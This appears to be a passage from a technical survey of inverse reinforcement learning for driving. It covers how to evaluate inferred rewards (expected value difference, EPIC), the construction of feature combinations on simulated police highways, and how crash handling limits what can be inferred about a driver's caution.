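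The *share of actions mispredicted* is the percentage of recorded steps at which the policy would have chosen a different action from the demonstrator. It counts all steps equally. Suppose a careful driver makes 1,200 decisions in two minutes and swerves in 12 of them. A model that always predicts "stay in lane" is wrong 1% of the time, but a car that followed it would hit everything the driver avoided. The measure also tests the policy only in states the demonstrator reached, so it misses how copied policies tend to drift away from those states.

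*Path error* is the usual measure for recorded human driving. It is typically the average distance in metres between the car's predicted and actual positions. It can be misleading because there is often more than one good path. Suppose drivers pass a stationary car 3 metres to its left half the time and 3 metres to its right otherwise. A model that always predicts the left path is off by 0 or 6 metres, or 3 on average. A model that predicts driving straight into the car is always off by 3 metres, so it gets the same score, or a better one if the measure squares the errors.

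On their taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues measured the share of each route's distance that the prediction matched. Their model reached 79%, but predicting the fastest route already reached 72%, so such a score should be reported alongside a simple baseline. They also reported the average log probability a model gave the routes drivers took. This measure doesn't favour the path through the middle, because a model can divide its probability between passing on the left and passing on the right. But it works only for models that produce probabilities, and a model can score well with a reward like the log-policy one.

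*Human ratings* come from people who watch the learned driving, or sit through it in a simulator, and judge how safe, natural or similar to the demonstrator's it is. Abbeel and Ng relied on an informal version when they concluded that their algorithm had "qualitatively" mimicked every style, and they put videos online. People can recognise a style that no listed feature captures. However, they judge only the driving they see, so they may miss a rare crash, and they cannot distinguish two rewards that produce the same clip.

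### Measures that need the true reward

*Expected value difference* is the true reward lost by driving according to the inferred reward:

EVD = w\*·μ(π\*) − w\*·μ(π̂)

Here π\* is the best policy for the true weights w\*, and π̂ is the best policy for the inferred weights. If the true weights are (0.2, −0.8) and the inferred weights are (0.3, −0.7), the car holds the right lane and earns 1.2 under the true weights, when the best policy would earn 1.4, so the loss is 0.2. If the inferred weights are (0.1, −0.9), the loss is zero. The measure ignores errors in the weights that don't lower the driver's true reward, and counts the others by how much they lower it.

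That last property can be misleading. A driver with weights of (0.25, −0.75) values swerving and holding the lane equally, at 1.75 each. If this driver swerves and the learned policy holds the lane, the loss is 0, although the learned policy is in contact with another car in one step out of ten. Ties under the inferred reward can also make the score arbitrary. If the inferred weights are all zero, every policy is optimal, and the score depends on which one the software returns. Multiplying the true reward by ten also multiplies the loss by ten, so researchers can't compare scores from different simulators without putting them on a common scale.

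The *angle* between the inferred weights ŵ and the true weights w\* is given by cos θ = ŵ·w\* / (‖ŵ‖‖w\*‖). Rescaling doesn't change it, but adding a constant does. The two versions of the nice weights above describe the same preferences, but they are 50 degrees apart if the calculation includes the collision weight and leaves out the nine unpublished weights. The weights (0.2, −0.8) and (0.3, −0.7) lead to different driving but are only 9 degrees apart.

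*Direct distances between reward functions* try to remove all three harmless changes before comparing. Gleave and colleagues introduced the best-known one, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in 2020. EPIC first replaces each reward R with a standard version that is the same for all shaped forms of R:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters inside the brackets are random states and actions from distributions that the experimenter chooses. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only by the three changes and 1 for exact opposites. For rewards that depend only on the state, ρ is the correlation between the two rewards across the chosen states. The distance between the two versions of the nice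 weights is 0, as it should be.

The result depends on which transitions the experimenter chooses. The standard choice draws s and s′ separately, so it includes impossible moves, such as a car jumping half a mile in a tenth of a second. DARD, a 2022 successor, uses a model of the environment to keep the comparison close to possible moves. The STARC distances, from 2023, give upper and lower limits on how much reward the worst policy choice could lose. All these distances require a true reward for comparison, so they cannot be used directly on recordings of human drivers.

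### A reward that works on one highway and fails on the next

A highway has two open lanes, and all the slow cars are in the right lane. A car that stays in the right lane for ten steps is in contact with another car in one of them, so its totals are (10, 1). The demonstrator cares only about avoiding contact, so the true weights are (0, −1). The demonstrator drives in the clear middle lane, for totals of (0, 0).

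If the projection algorithm starts from the policy of holding the right lane, its first trial weights are (0, 0) − (10, 1) = (−10, −1). The best policy under these weights is to stay in the middle lane, which matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops. The inferred reward penalizes contact slightly and the right lane strongly.

On a new highway, all the slow cars are in the middle lane. The demonstrator moves to the right lane. The learned policy stays in the middle lane and keeps hitting cars, because under the inferred weights that costs 1 in total, while staying in the right lane would cost 100. The measures come out as follows, with the EPIC distance calculated over the states visited by a car that picks its lane at random:

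| Measure | Training highway | New highway |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between feature expectations | 0 | 10.05 |
| Share of actions mispredicted | 0% | 100% |
| Expected value difference | 0 | 1 |
| Angle between weights | 84° | 84° |
| EPIC distance | 0.60 | 0.77 |

On the training highway, every measure based on driving gives a perfect score. Expected value difference does too, because it uses the true reward only to judge a policy on that highway. The angle and the EPIC distance both reveal the problem, but neither shows that the result will be a collision.

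A *transfer test* checks for this kind of failure by computing a new policy for the inferred reward in a different environment. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun calculated expected value difference on the highway used for inference and on four other randomly generated highways, repeating each test eight times. With yes-or-no features, methods that had fairly similar results on the training highway differed much more on the new ones. They scored the best deterministic policy for every method, because scoring noisy policies would have put the methods that don't model a noisy driver at a disadvantage.

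The new road has to be one where the competing rewards lead to different driving. In the example, the bad reward would have earned another perfect score on a new stretch of highway if the slow cars were again in the right lane. Levine and colleagues used new stretches of highway in 2010 to test whether a policy copes with new positions of the other cars, but these can't separate two preferences that always go together in that kind of traffic.

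### Choosing one reward from those that fit

Many popular methods use whichever reward they find that fits. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that there is no particular reason to choose that reward and that these methods don't estimate the possible loss. They suggest considering every reward that fits and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across them.

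If the right-lane weight a and the crash penalty c on the toy highway are scaled to add up to 1, the demonstration shows only that a is between 0 and 1/4. On a busier road, swerving might give totals of (5, 0) instead of (7, 0), while holding the lane still gives (10, 1). Swerving would then score 0.5 less than holding the lane if a is 1/4, but 1 more if a is 0. Swerving therefore has the smaller worst-case loss, but a mixed policy that swerves on two drives out of three reduces the expected loss to at most 1/3.

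Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. If it is close to zero, the remaining ambiguity hardly matters for that task, and if it is large, the experimenter needs more data. The guarantee depends on having the right model of how the driver chooses, since otherwise the true reward may not be among those considered. It also covers only the driver's own reward, and a passenger would probably not accept a car that drives into others on a third of its trips, even if the driver it learned from might not have minded. The general rule can be hard to compute, and their algorithm handles only the task of estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

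*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, a second 2025 paper by the same two researchers, describes the worst-case rule as potentially too cautious and averages over the fitting rewards instead. Averaging requires deciding how much weight to give each reward. The paper proves that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others before any driving has been observed. It corrects this by limiting the long-run values that a reward can produce, rather than the reward itself.

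For a driver who always acts optimally, the resulting average is 1 for the action the driver took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. For a maximum-entropy driver, it is the log-policy reward again. Averaging evenly over all the rewards that fit therefore produces a reward for repeating what the driver did. In a small grid test where the arrow actions moved in the opposite directions from before, the resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrated actions. For driving, using this average loses most of the advantages a reward has over a copied policy.

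Another option is to assume that the true reward has a simple structure. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with rewards that can change over time. It starts from a formula for all the rewards that fit a maximum-entropy demonstrator, then narrows them down by assuming either that the reward rarely changes or that a small number of features can describe it. The first assumption would suit a driver whose preferences stay the same for most of a drive, but not one who grows a little more impatient at every step.

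Collecting demonstrations on more than one road reduces the need to choose between rewards that fit the same driving. In the two-lane example, watching the demonstrator on the second highway would immediately show which reward is correct. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite results showing that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity, then ask which environments to use when demonstrations are expensive. Their method first cycles through the available environments, then requests each further demonstration where it expects to learn most about the reward. They mention driving simulators as a natural use, since changing the road conditions costs little compared with a skilled person's time.

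They tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and five actions, scoring it by the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments. After 100 demonstrations from a varied set of ten environments, the largest loss was 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.20 when they came from each environment in turn, and 0.14 with the two-stage method. Without the first stage, it was 0.13. When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, choosing between them made no difference.

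In another test, the method often picked mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. These were useful because the demonstrator wandered evenly among the reachable squares, which showed that those squares were all worth the same. An empty highway could serve a similar purpose for driving, because with no cars to avoid, the driver's choice of lane depends only on which lane they prefer.

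Villin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the loss in new environments. One part of the bound shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other part comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. The proof assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the amount of noise in the demonstrator's choices is known. If the assumed noise level is wrong, the bound grows in proportion to how far the demonstrator is from optimal under the assumed model. An experimenter can set both the features and the noise when a program drives, but has to guess them when a person drives.

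## The features that represent driving preferences

Most of the methods described so far take a list of features as given and infer only their weights. A driver's preference that the listed features can't express can't appear in the inferred reward, however much driving the method observes. A longer list helps only up to a point, because the method may wrongly give weight to features the driver doesn't care about. Much of the work on simulated highways since 2010 has therefore tried to derive the few combinations that matter from a long list of simple features.

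### What each kind of feature can express

| Kind | Examples | A preference it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Lane, off the road, next to the road's edge | Keep right |
| Relation to other vehicles | Distance to the nearest car, time to collision | Leave room in front |
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, jerk | Get there quickly, or smoothly |
| Category | Police or civilian, car or motorcycle | Give motorcycles more room |
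| Action | Brake, accelerate, change lane | Avoid changing lanes |

Position features are the simplest, since a car is either in a lane or not. For distance, a single weight on the gap in metres would make an extra metre count as much at 200 metres as at 2, whereas most drivers presumably stop caring once they have enough room. The usual solution is to split the distance into ranges and give each range its own yes-or-no feature, so that the reward can vary in any pattern from one range to the next.

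The simulated car in *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* has 13 distance sensors with 16 ranges each, for a total of 208 features. After 90 demonstrations, the inferred weights rise with distance for the sensor pointing straight ahead but peak at shorter distances for sensors at wider angles, a pattern that a single weight per sensor could not have captured.

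One of the side sensors has its highest weight at the shortest distance. The paper attributes this to the demonstrator's preference for driving next to the wall at the edge of the highway. But the features don't distinguish a wall from a car, so the inferred reward would presumably also favour driving right beside another car. Distances that a sensor never reported have a weight of 0. For the side sensors, these include all distances greater than the width of the highway, so the reward would not distinguish between those distances on a wider road.

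Time to collision is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a gap of 20 metres, a distance feature has the same value whether the gap is closing at 5 m/s or 1 m/s, but the time to collision is 4 seconds in the first case and 20 seconds in the second.

Motion features are useful only where the car's speed can change, so they are not useful on the 2004 highway, where speed is fixed. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is a common measure of how smooth a ride feels. A reward can depend only on what the state includes, so a jerk feature requires the state to include at least the car's previous acceleration. Adding five levels of acceleration would multiply the number of states by five and make each sweep of the basic solution method take 25 times as long. In the experiment with 13 sensors, jerk was not part of the reward and was only checked afterwards,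 to confirm that the learned policy's jerk was close to the demonstrator's.

A reward that depends only on the state also can't express a preference for certain actions, as You, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning and deep inverse reinforcement learning*, point out. They built a five-lane simulator with bends and wrote two true rewards for it, one for a driver who likes to overtake and one for a driver who likes to tailgate:

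| Feature | Overtaking driver | Tailgating driver |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Brake | −0.625 | −0.5 |
| Change lane | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| Use the inside of a bend | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Follow directly behind a vehicle | 0 | 0.225 |
| Collision | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The penalty for changing lanes expresses a reluctance that the 2004 highway's features could not. The penalty for braking is more than three times the penalty for a collision, so a person with these preferences would rather hit a car than brake. The simulated driver never faces that choice, because holding the current speed is always safe in this simulator. Even a small collision penalty is enough to deter the overtaking driver from accelerating into the car ahead, which earns 0.075 − 0.15 = −0.075, while holding speed earns 0. The same weights could be dangerous in a simulator where the car sometimes has to brake.

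### Fast, but not near the police

Category features make it possible to express preferences about particular vehicles, but they don't always work as part of a weighted sum. Levine and colleagues used a driver who goes as fast as possible but avoids driving at more than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. A simple reward for this driver, with invented numbers, is:

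| | No police nearby | Police nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Up to twice the speed of traffic | 0 | 0 |
| Faster | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the features are F, which is 1 when the car is driving faster than twice the speed of traffic, and N, which is 1 when police are nearby. A linear reward is aF + bN. To match the table, a must be 1 (fast, no police), b must be 0 (slow, police), and a + b must be −1 (fast, police). No weights meet all three conditions. Adding a constant doesn't help, since it changes all four cells by the same amount.

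In a weighted sum, going fast is worth the same amount whether or not police are nearby. Splitting speed and distance into narrower ranges doesn't solve this problem. The reward can then follow any curve in speed and any curve in distance, but it still adds the two together.

Giving N a negative weight as a compromise can make matters worse, because penalizing every step near the police adds an incentive to speed past them. At twice the speed of traffic, the car gains on a police car moving with traffic at the speed of traffic. At four times the speed of traffic, it gains three times as quickly and spends a third as long nearby.

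A third feature, "F and N", solves this problem. It is 1 only when the car is driving fast near police. The reward F − 2(F and N) then matches the table exactly and is linear in F and "F and N". Whether a preference is linear therefore depends on the feature list. An experimenter who already knew the police rule could add the combined feature by hand, but the purpose of reward inference is to discover such rules.

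### Building combinations of features

In 2010, Levine and colleagues published a method that constructs the combinations automatically. From a large collection of simple component features, it picks those relevant to the demonstrated driving and joins them with "and". It outputs a reward function and the features that function uses. The reward function can be used on any new road where the component features can be measured.

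They tested it with two simulated drivers. The "lawful" one drives fast but doesn't speed in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drives fast but doesn't speed near police cars. Each rule combines speed with something else, so neither is a weighted sum of separate features. For the lawful driver, Levine and colleagues reported these results, where a speed of 1 is the speed of traffic:

| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
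|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost, starting from a lane feature | 25.6% | 0.086 | 1.503 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random baseline | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

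Maximum margin planning (MMP) is a linear method from 2006. MMPBoost extends it by training classifiers to distinguish the demonstrated path from the best path under the current reward, then using the classifiers as new features.

Feature construction did best on the first two measures and came close to the best on speed. Abbeel and Ng's method hardly beat the random baseline, even on the distance between feature expectations, which it is designed to reduce. This may be because its guarantee applies to a mixture of policies, whereas a test like this one normally scores a single policy.

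The share of mispredicted actions understates the gap between feature construction and the other methods. MMP mispredicted only about four percentage points more actions than feature construction, but its car drove a short distance and then slowed to the speed of traffic, less than half the demonstrator's average. Average speed can also mislead. The version of MMPBoost that started from a speed feature matched the demonstrator's average exactly, but videos showed that it sometimes sped in the right lane, the one thing the lawful driver avoids. The results for the outlaw were similar, and the same version of MMPBoost often sped near police cars.

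### Why irrelevant features do harm

Levine and colleagues blame irrelevant features for the failure of standard MMPBoost. A later version of the police highway, described below, has 31 simple features. Four give the car's speed, three give its lane, and 24 show whether a vehicle of a certain type is within a certain distance. The police rule depends on only six of them (the four speed features and one distance feature for each of the two types of police vehicle), so the other 25 are irrelevant.

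The projection algorithm takes its weights from differences in feature totals. If the driver happened to pass few motorcycles during the demonstration, the motorcycle features get negative weights, even though the driver doesn't care about motorcycles. One such weight may do little harm, but 25 of them can outweigh the features that matter. A longer demonstration would reduce the differences that come from chance, but it wouldn't remove those that come from the traffic, such as when most motorcycles are in a lane the driver avoids for another reason.

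Leaving features out at the start is not enough either, because the two MMPBoost versions that began with a single feature could still add any of the others through their classifiers. Levine and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the classifiers, which compare only the demonstrated path and the current best one. A distractor that happens to separate these two paths looks useful. Feature construction uses all the states when it chooses a reward, so it can account for a new feature's effect elsewhere on the road.

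### A Gaussian process for the reward

Feature construction assumes that the demonstrator drives perfectly. If the driver makes mistakes, the method may construct extra rules to explain them. In a test on a grid of coloured objects with an imperfect demonstrator, it inferred an overly complex reward under which the mistakes would have been optimal. In 2011, Levine and colleagues combined the maximum-entropy model of a noisy driver with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The Gaussian process assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards, and its *kernel* defines how similar two states are:

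k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ Σ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² )

Here x and x′ are the lists of feature values in two states, β controls how much rewards vary overall, and λₖ is the relevance of feature k. Suppose a car is driving at top speed in two states that differ only in the distance to a police car ahead, which is one car-length in the first state and five in the second. If the relevance of police distance is 0, the kernel has its highest value, β, and the two states must have the same reward. If the relevance is 0.5, the kernel falls to about 2% of β, and the two rewards are almost independent.

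A distractor with a relevance of 0 has no effect on the reward. When speed and police distance are both relevant, "fast near police" is not similar to either "fast on an open road" or "slow near police", so it can have its own reward without a separate combined feature.

The method learns the relevances and the rewards together. It picks a set of reference states, which includes all those in the demonstrations and some random ones, and searches for the values that maximise

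log P(driving | rewards) + log P(rewards, relevances)

The first term measures how well the rewards explain the driving under the maximum-entropy model. The second favours simple kernels and rewards that fit them, and it includes a penalty of log(λₖ + 1) for each feature. Raising a feature's relevance from 0 to 1 increases the penalty by 0.69, but raising it from 100 to 101 increases it by only 0.01, so the penalty mainly discourages adding new features.

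The kernel then gives the reward for any other state, including states on a new highway, as a weighted combination of the rewards at the reference states. A state unlike all the reference states gets a reward close to 0. Levine and colleagues suggest that the method could also use the Gaussian process's uncertainty about such states to drive cautiously, but they did not test this.

The basic kernel suits rewards that change gradually, but the police rule has a sharp limit at two car-lengths. So for features measured as exact distances, Levine and colleagues used a version that can stretch the scale around a threshold and compress it elsewhere. This made the search more likely to get stuck on a poor answer, so they had to restart it from several random points.

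### The police task

The highway for this test had three lanes and was 64 car-lengths long. The tested car could drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The features were its lane, its speed, and its distances to the nearest car, motorcycle, civilian vehicle and police vehicle, ahead and behind, in different lanes. Each 32-step demonstration came from a noisy simulated driver who followed the police rule.

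With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process lost only slightly less true reward than earlier methods on the training highways, but much less on new ones. Levine and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods had found a reasonable reward but expressed it through the wrong features. Similarly, the inferred reward in the previous section's two-lane example penalised the right lane instead of contact. With exact distances as features, the linear methods had difficulty even on the training highways.

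A person also did the driving task, trying not to exceed twice the speed of traffic near police. Because the experimenters had chosen this rule, they could still calculate how much true reward each method lost, assuming the person had adopted it. The Gaussian process did better than the earlier methods and about as well as it had with simulated demonstrations. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the maximum-entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well. The evidence is fairly weak, because someone following one assigned rule in a simple simulator may make simpler mistakes than a driver with many preferences of their own.

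Levine and colleagues say they intentionally chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. When the right features are already available, they expect the linear maximum-entropy method to do about as well as theirs. On the police highway, one extra feature for speeding near police would have closed much of the gap. But they say that in practice it is often hard to ensure the right features are on the list. Even so, the true reward in their test depended only on features that the method had. The Gaussian process can learn which of the listed features matter and how they combine, but it can't learn that a driver cares about something that none of those features measure.

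### Later methods on the police highway

The Gaussian process produces a reward, but not a rule that a person can read. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim returned to logical combinations and added a model of a noisy driver. Each combination can include a simple feature, include its opposite, or leave it out, so the 31 features of their police highway allow 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, combinations. Their method assumes that the reward uses only a few features and a few combinations, then samples sets of combinations and weights according to how well they explain the driving.

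The 2010 method assigns only one combination to each state, so it needs a separate one for every case. Choi and Kim's method lets several apply at once. On a grid of coloured objects, it found four combinations where the 2010 method produced 21. The true reward was 1 near both of two colours and −2 near only the first. The inferred rewards were 8.61 near both and −11.53 near only the first, with a further −7.29 if a third, irrelevant colour was within nine squares. The extra penalty brings the total to −18.82, which is about −2.2 times 8.61 and close to the true ratio of −2. Because the combinations are readable, a reader can see that the method found the right rule but also included an irrelevant colour.

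On the police highway, Choi and Kim's method lost less true reward than the 2010 method but slightly more than the Gaussian process. The rewards inferred by Choi and Kim's method and the Gaussian process both looked very similar to the true one. Researchers who want to understand a driver may accept the slightly larger loss to get a rule they can read.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) questioned the assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards. They used a grid of red and blue squares, where a state's reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine squares in its neighbourhood are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. Changing one square can turn the best reward into the worst, and two patterns that differ in eight squares can have the same reward. Their method uses one layer of Gaussian processes to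 turn the original features into new ones and another to turn the new features into a reward. On this grid, the ordinary Gaussian process did well in training but much worse than the two-layer version in new environments.

The police rule is simpler because it needs only one combination of speed and distance. On a highway of 32 car-lengths, both kinds of Gaussian process beat the linear methods, and the two-layer version lost the least true reward. Jin and colleagues found that its policy also broke the speed rule least often. Measuring violations separately from total reward is useful because a policy could make up for speeding near police by driving faster everywhere else.

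Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the model of the driver instead. The standard maximum-entropy model has the same amount of noise in every state. Theirs lets the noise μ(s) depend on the features of the state and learns it along with the reward:

P(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / μ(s) )

Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in state s. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the driver is 2.7 times as likely to take it when μ is 1, and 55 times as likely when μ is 0.25. If μ varies by state, a driver could choose the higher-value action more reliably next to a police car than on an empty road.

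Bui and colleagues added adjustable noise to the linear maximum-entropy method and to the Gaussian process. On training highways, the new versions clearly beat the originals, especially with few demonstrations. On new highways, the improvement was modest with yes-or-no features, and with exact distances all four methods performed about equally well. The gains may have been smaller there because the adjustable noise partly fits the training road. A linear reward can't express the police rule, but extra noise near police makes the modelled driver speed less often there.

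Bui and colleagues used Levine and colleagues' software and settings, yet with exact distances the Gaussian process had no clear advantage over the linear method on new highways. Its large advantage in the 2011 test may therefore depend on details of how the highway and the demonstrations are set up.

### Neural networks as reward functions

A neural network can represent combinations of features without anyone listing them. *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* doesn't use its network this way, since its reward is still a weighted sum of features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) made the reward itself a neural network, which can transfer to new scenarios with the same features.

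The five-lane highway study by You and colleagues used a neural network as the reward function. Its inputs describe the positions of the vehicles around the car and whether the road is straight or bends left or right, and its outputs are the rewards for five actions. The researchers generated 500 demonstrations of 1,500 steps each from the overtaking driver and from the tailgating driver. Training on whole demonstrations did not converge, which they attribute to the length of the data and the randomness of the traffic. When they split the demonstrations into pieces of one or five steps, the resulting policies agreed with the original ones at least 99% of the time.

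The network imitates the drivers well, but this is weak evidence that it found their preferences. With 960 states and five actions, the network has 4,800 rewards to set. A reward that only recorded the drivers' habits, like the log-policy reward in the previous section, could achieve the same score. You and colleagues wrote the true rewards themselves, so they could have compared the inferred rewards with the true ones or tested them in different traffic, but they reported only how well the policies matched.

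## What a crash signal can and cannot teach

In the 2004 highway simulator, a crash is one of 15 features, and the car keeps driving afterwards. In other simulators, a crash ends the run, is forbidden by a rule, or is counted by the experimenter only after the test. How a simulator handles crashes affects what we can infer about a driver from careful driving.

### Four uses of a crash

A crash can be *a feature with an unknown weight*, such as a distance of 0 in Abbeel and Ng's simulator. The method must then infer from the driving whether the driver minds crashes, and how much.

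A crash can also end a vehicle's run, as it does in the simulator of *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, where leaving the road has the same effect. The reward function needs no separate weight for crashes, because the vehicle collects no more reward after one.

If a crash is treated as *a constraint*, the car must never crash, whatever the reward. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019) put collisions, leaving the road and hard braking in a forbidden set, to which the learned policy had to assign zero probability.

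Finally, crashes can be *used only for scoring*. The experimenter counts them after the method has finished, and the total does not affect the inferred reward.

In many experiments, a crash both deducts points and ends the run. In the three-lane task that Lee and colleagues gave to students, the deduction was 200 points. A student who crashed early lost those points plus everything they would have earned in the rest of the run, so students' caution doesn't show which loss they were trying to avoid.

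### Why crash-free driving gives only a lower bound

Suppose overtaking is worth 1 to a driver and causes a crash with probability p. If the crash penalty is C, overtaking is worth 1 − pC on average. With p = 0.001, a driver who always picks the better option stays behind only if C is at least 1,000. Staying behind therefore sets a lower limit on C but doesn't show how far above that limit C is, since a driver with a penalty of 2,000 and a driver with a penalty of a million would make the same choice.

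An upper bound has to come from a risk the driver takes. If the same driver overtakes when the crash probability is 0.0001, then C is at most 10,000. For a manoeuvre worth g, the two rules are:

- declined: C ≥ g/p
- accepted: C ≤ g/p

Small simulated highways offer few choices of this kind because the other cars move by simple rules, so a crash is often either certain or impossible. Avoiding a certain crash shows only that the crash penalty is larger than the reward lost by avoiding it, which is where the condition c > 3a on the toy highway came from.

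The probability in these rules is the one the driver believes. A driver who wrongly thinks overtaking is perfectly safe makes the same choice as one who knows the risk and doesn't mind it. An observer who uses the true probability will conclude that both care little about crashing.

Allowing for a noisy driver doesn't remove the problem. Under the maximum-entropy model, the chance of declining is 1/(1 + exp(1 − pC)). With p = 0.001, this gives:

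| Crash penalty | Chance of declining once | Chance of declining 100 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | Almost 0 |
| 2,000 | 73% | Almost 0 |
| 5,000 | 98.2% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

After a hundred refusals, a penalty of 2,000 is very unlikely, but 10,000 and a million fit the data almost equally well. The fit keeps improving slightly as the penalty grows, so a method that only maximises the fit never settles on a value.

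*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a version of this problem with recorded traffic on US Highway 101. For each five-second scene, the method generates about 30 paths the driver could have taken and simulates the result of each. Some of these paths hit another vehicle or the kerb. The maximum-entropy update changes each weight in proportion to the difference between the driver's feature total and the model's expected total. A driver who never crashes always has a collision total of 0, so every update makes the collision weight more negative as long as some of the generated paths crash. Only a regularisation term, which pulls all the weights towards 0, stops this. The final collision weight would therefore depend partly on the strength of that term and on how many of the generated paths crash.

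The researchers instead fixed the collision weight at −10, and report that this modelled the drivers more accurately than learning it did. Since they scaled every feature to a maximum of 1, a path with the highest collision value is about 22,000 times less likely than an otherwise identical path without a collision, which is enough to rule out crashes in the model. The paper infers other weights separately for each driver, but because this one is fixed, it can't show that one driver fears crashes more than another.

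Differences in caution would have to appear in other features. One of them measures the risk from the vehicle in front as e⁻ʰ, where h is the time in seconds that the driver's car would take to reach that vehicle's present position, so the risk is 0.37 at one second and 0.14 at two. Every scene provides some data on how much weight a driver gives this feature. But a driver may leave a two-second gap because they fear a crash or because they dislike being close to other cars. If the car in front could never brake suddenly, only the driver who fears a crash would close the gap.

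### When a crash ends the run

When a crash ends the run, the driver gets none of the reward that the rest of the drive would have brought. If that reward is positive, the driver has a reason to avoid crashes even if the crash itself has a weight of 0, whereas a negative reward gives the driver a reason to crash.

The weights that Abbeel and Ng published for the "nice" style can illustrate both cases. The example assumes that a collision ends the run (in their experiments it did not), that γ = 0.99, and that the nine unpublished weights are 0. The nice demonstrator collects about 0.021 per step, so driving on is worth 0.021/(1 − 0.99), or about 2.1. A car that immediately hits another in the right lane collects 0.0318 − 0.0767, or about −0.04. The lost future reward is about 28 times as large as the collision weight, so a driver with the same position weights and no dislike of collisions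 would still avoid them.

Now subtract 0.05 from each of the five position weights. This constant shift would leave the best policy unchanged if runs never ended, but here it reverses the choice:

| | Published weights | Position weights 0.05 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Drive on like the demonstrator | 2.1 | −2.9 |
| Crash at once in the right lane | −0.04 | −0.09 |

Driving on now has a return of about −2.9, while crashing at once has a return of only about −0.1, so the best policy is to hit the nearest car. Even driving perfectly in the right lane forever would be worse than crashing, with a return of −1.8. Subtracting as little as 0.023 makes an immediate crash better than the demonstrator's driving.

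One remedy is to treat the end of the run as a state in which the car stays forever, and to subtract the constant there too. This lowers the crash's value by another 0.05 per step from the next step on, or 4.95 in total, to about −5.0. Driving on is then better by 2.2 again, as it was under the published weights. But if the demonstrations come from a highway where runs never end, every constant fits them equally well. Someone who reuses the inferred weights in a simulator where crashes end the run has to choose the constant without evidence from the demonstrations.

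This problem occurs in practice in *adversarial* reward inference, the approach that *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* uses. A classifier estimates the probability D that a piece of driving came from a real person, and the reward is

r = log D − log(1 − D)

If D is 0.1, the reward is about −2.2. The classifier usually recognises simulated driving, so the average reward is negative, and vehicles often learn to end their runs as quickly as possible. An earlier version of the method added 5 to the reward at every step, which turns −2.2 into 2.8. But a more accurate classifier might give a D of 0.005, and the reward of −5.3 would still be negative after adding 5, so a better classifier could lead to more crashes.

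The 2025 paper replaces the fixed 5 with an offset that it recalculates during training to keep the average reward at a chosen target. It compares the two offsets in an otherwise identical model, on two sets of drone-recorded traffic. With the new offset, the share of vehicles that collided with other vehicles fell from 1.09% to 0.67% on the first set and from 1.38% to 0.70% on the second. The average distance from the real driver's final position barely changed on the first set (7.86 to 7.79 metres) and rose on the second (8.51 to 9.05 metres).

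The researchers chose targets of 9 and 33 per step after trying values from 1 to 39. Higher targets generally reduced collisions, but beyond a certain point the simulated vehicles strayed further from where the real ones had gone. The offset therefore works as a crash penalty set by the researchers. With their discount factor of 0.95, an average reward of 33 per step would make an endless run worth 660, and a crash would forfeit all of it. A low collision rate is useful in a traffic simulator, but in this case it is weak evidence of how much the recorded drivers minded crashing.

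### Deciding in advance that crashes are bad

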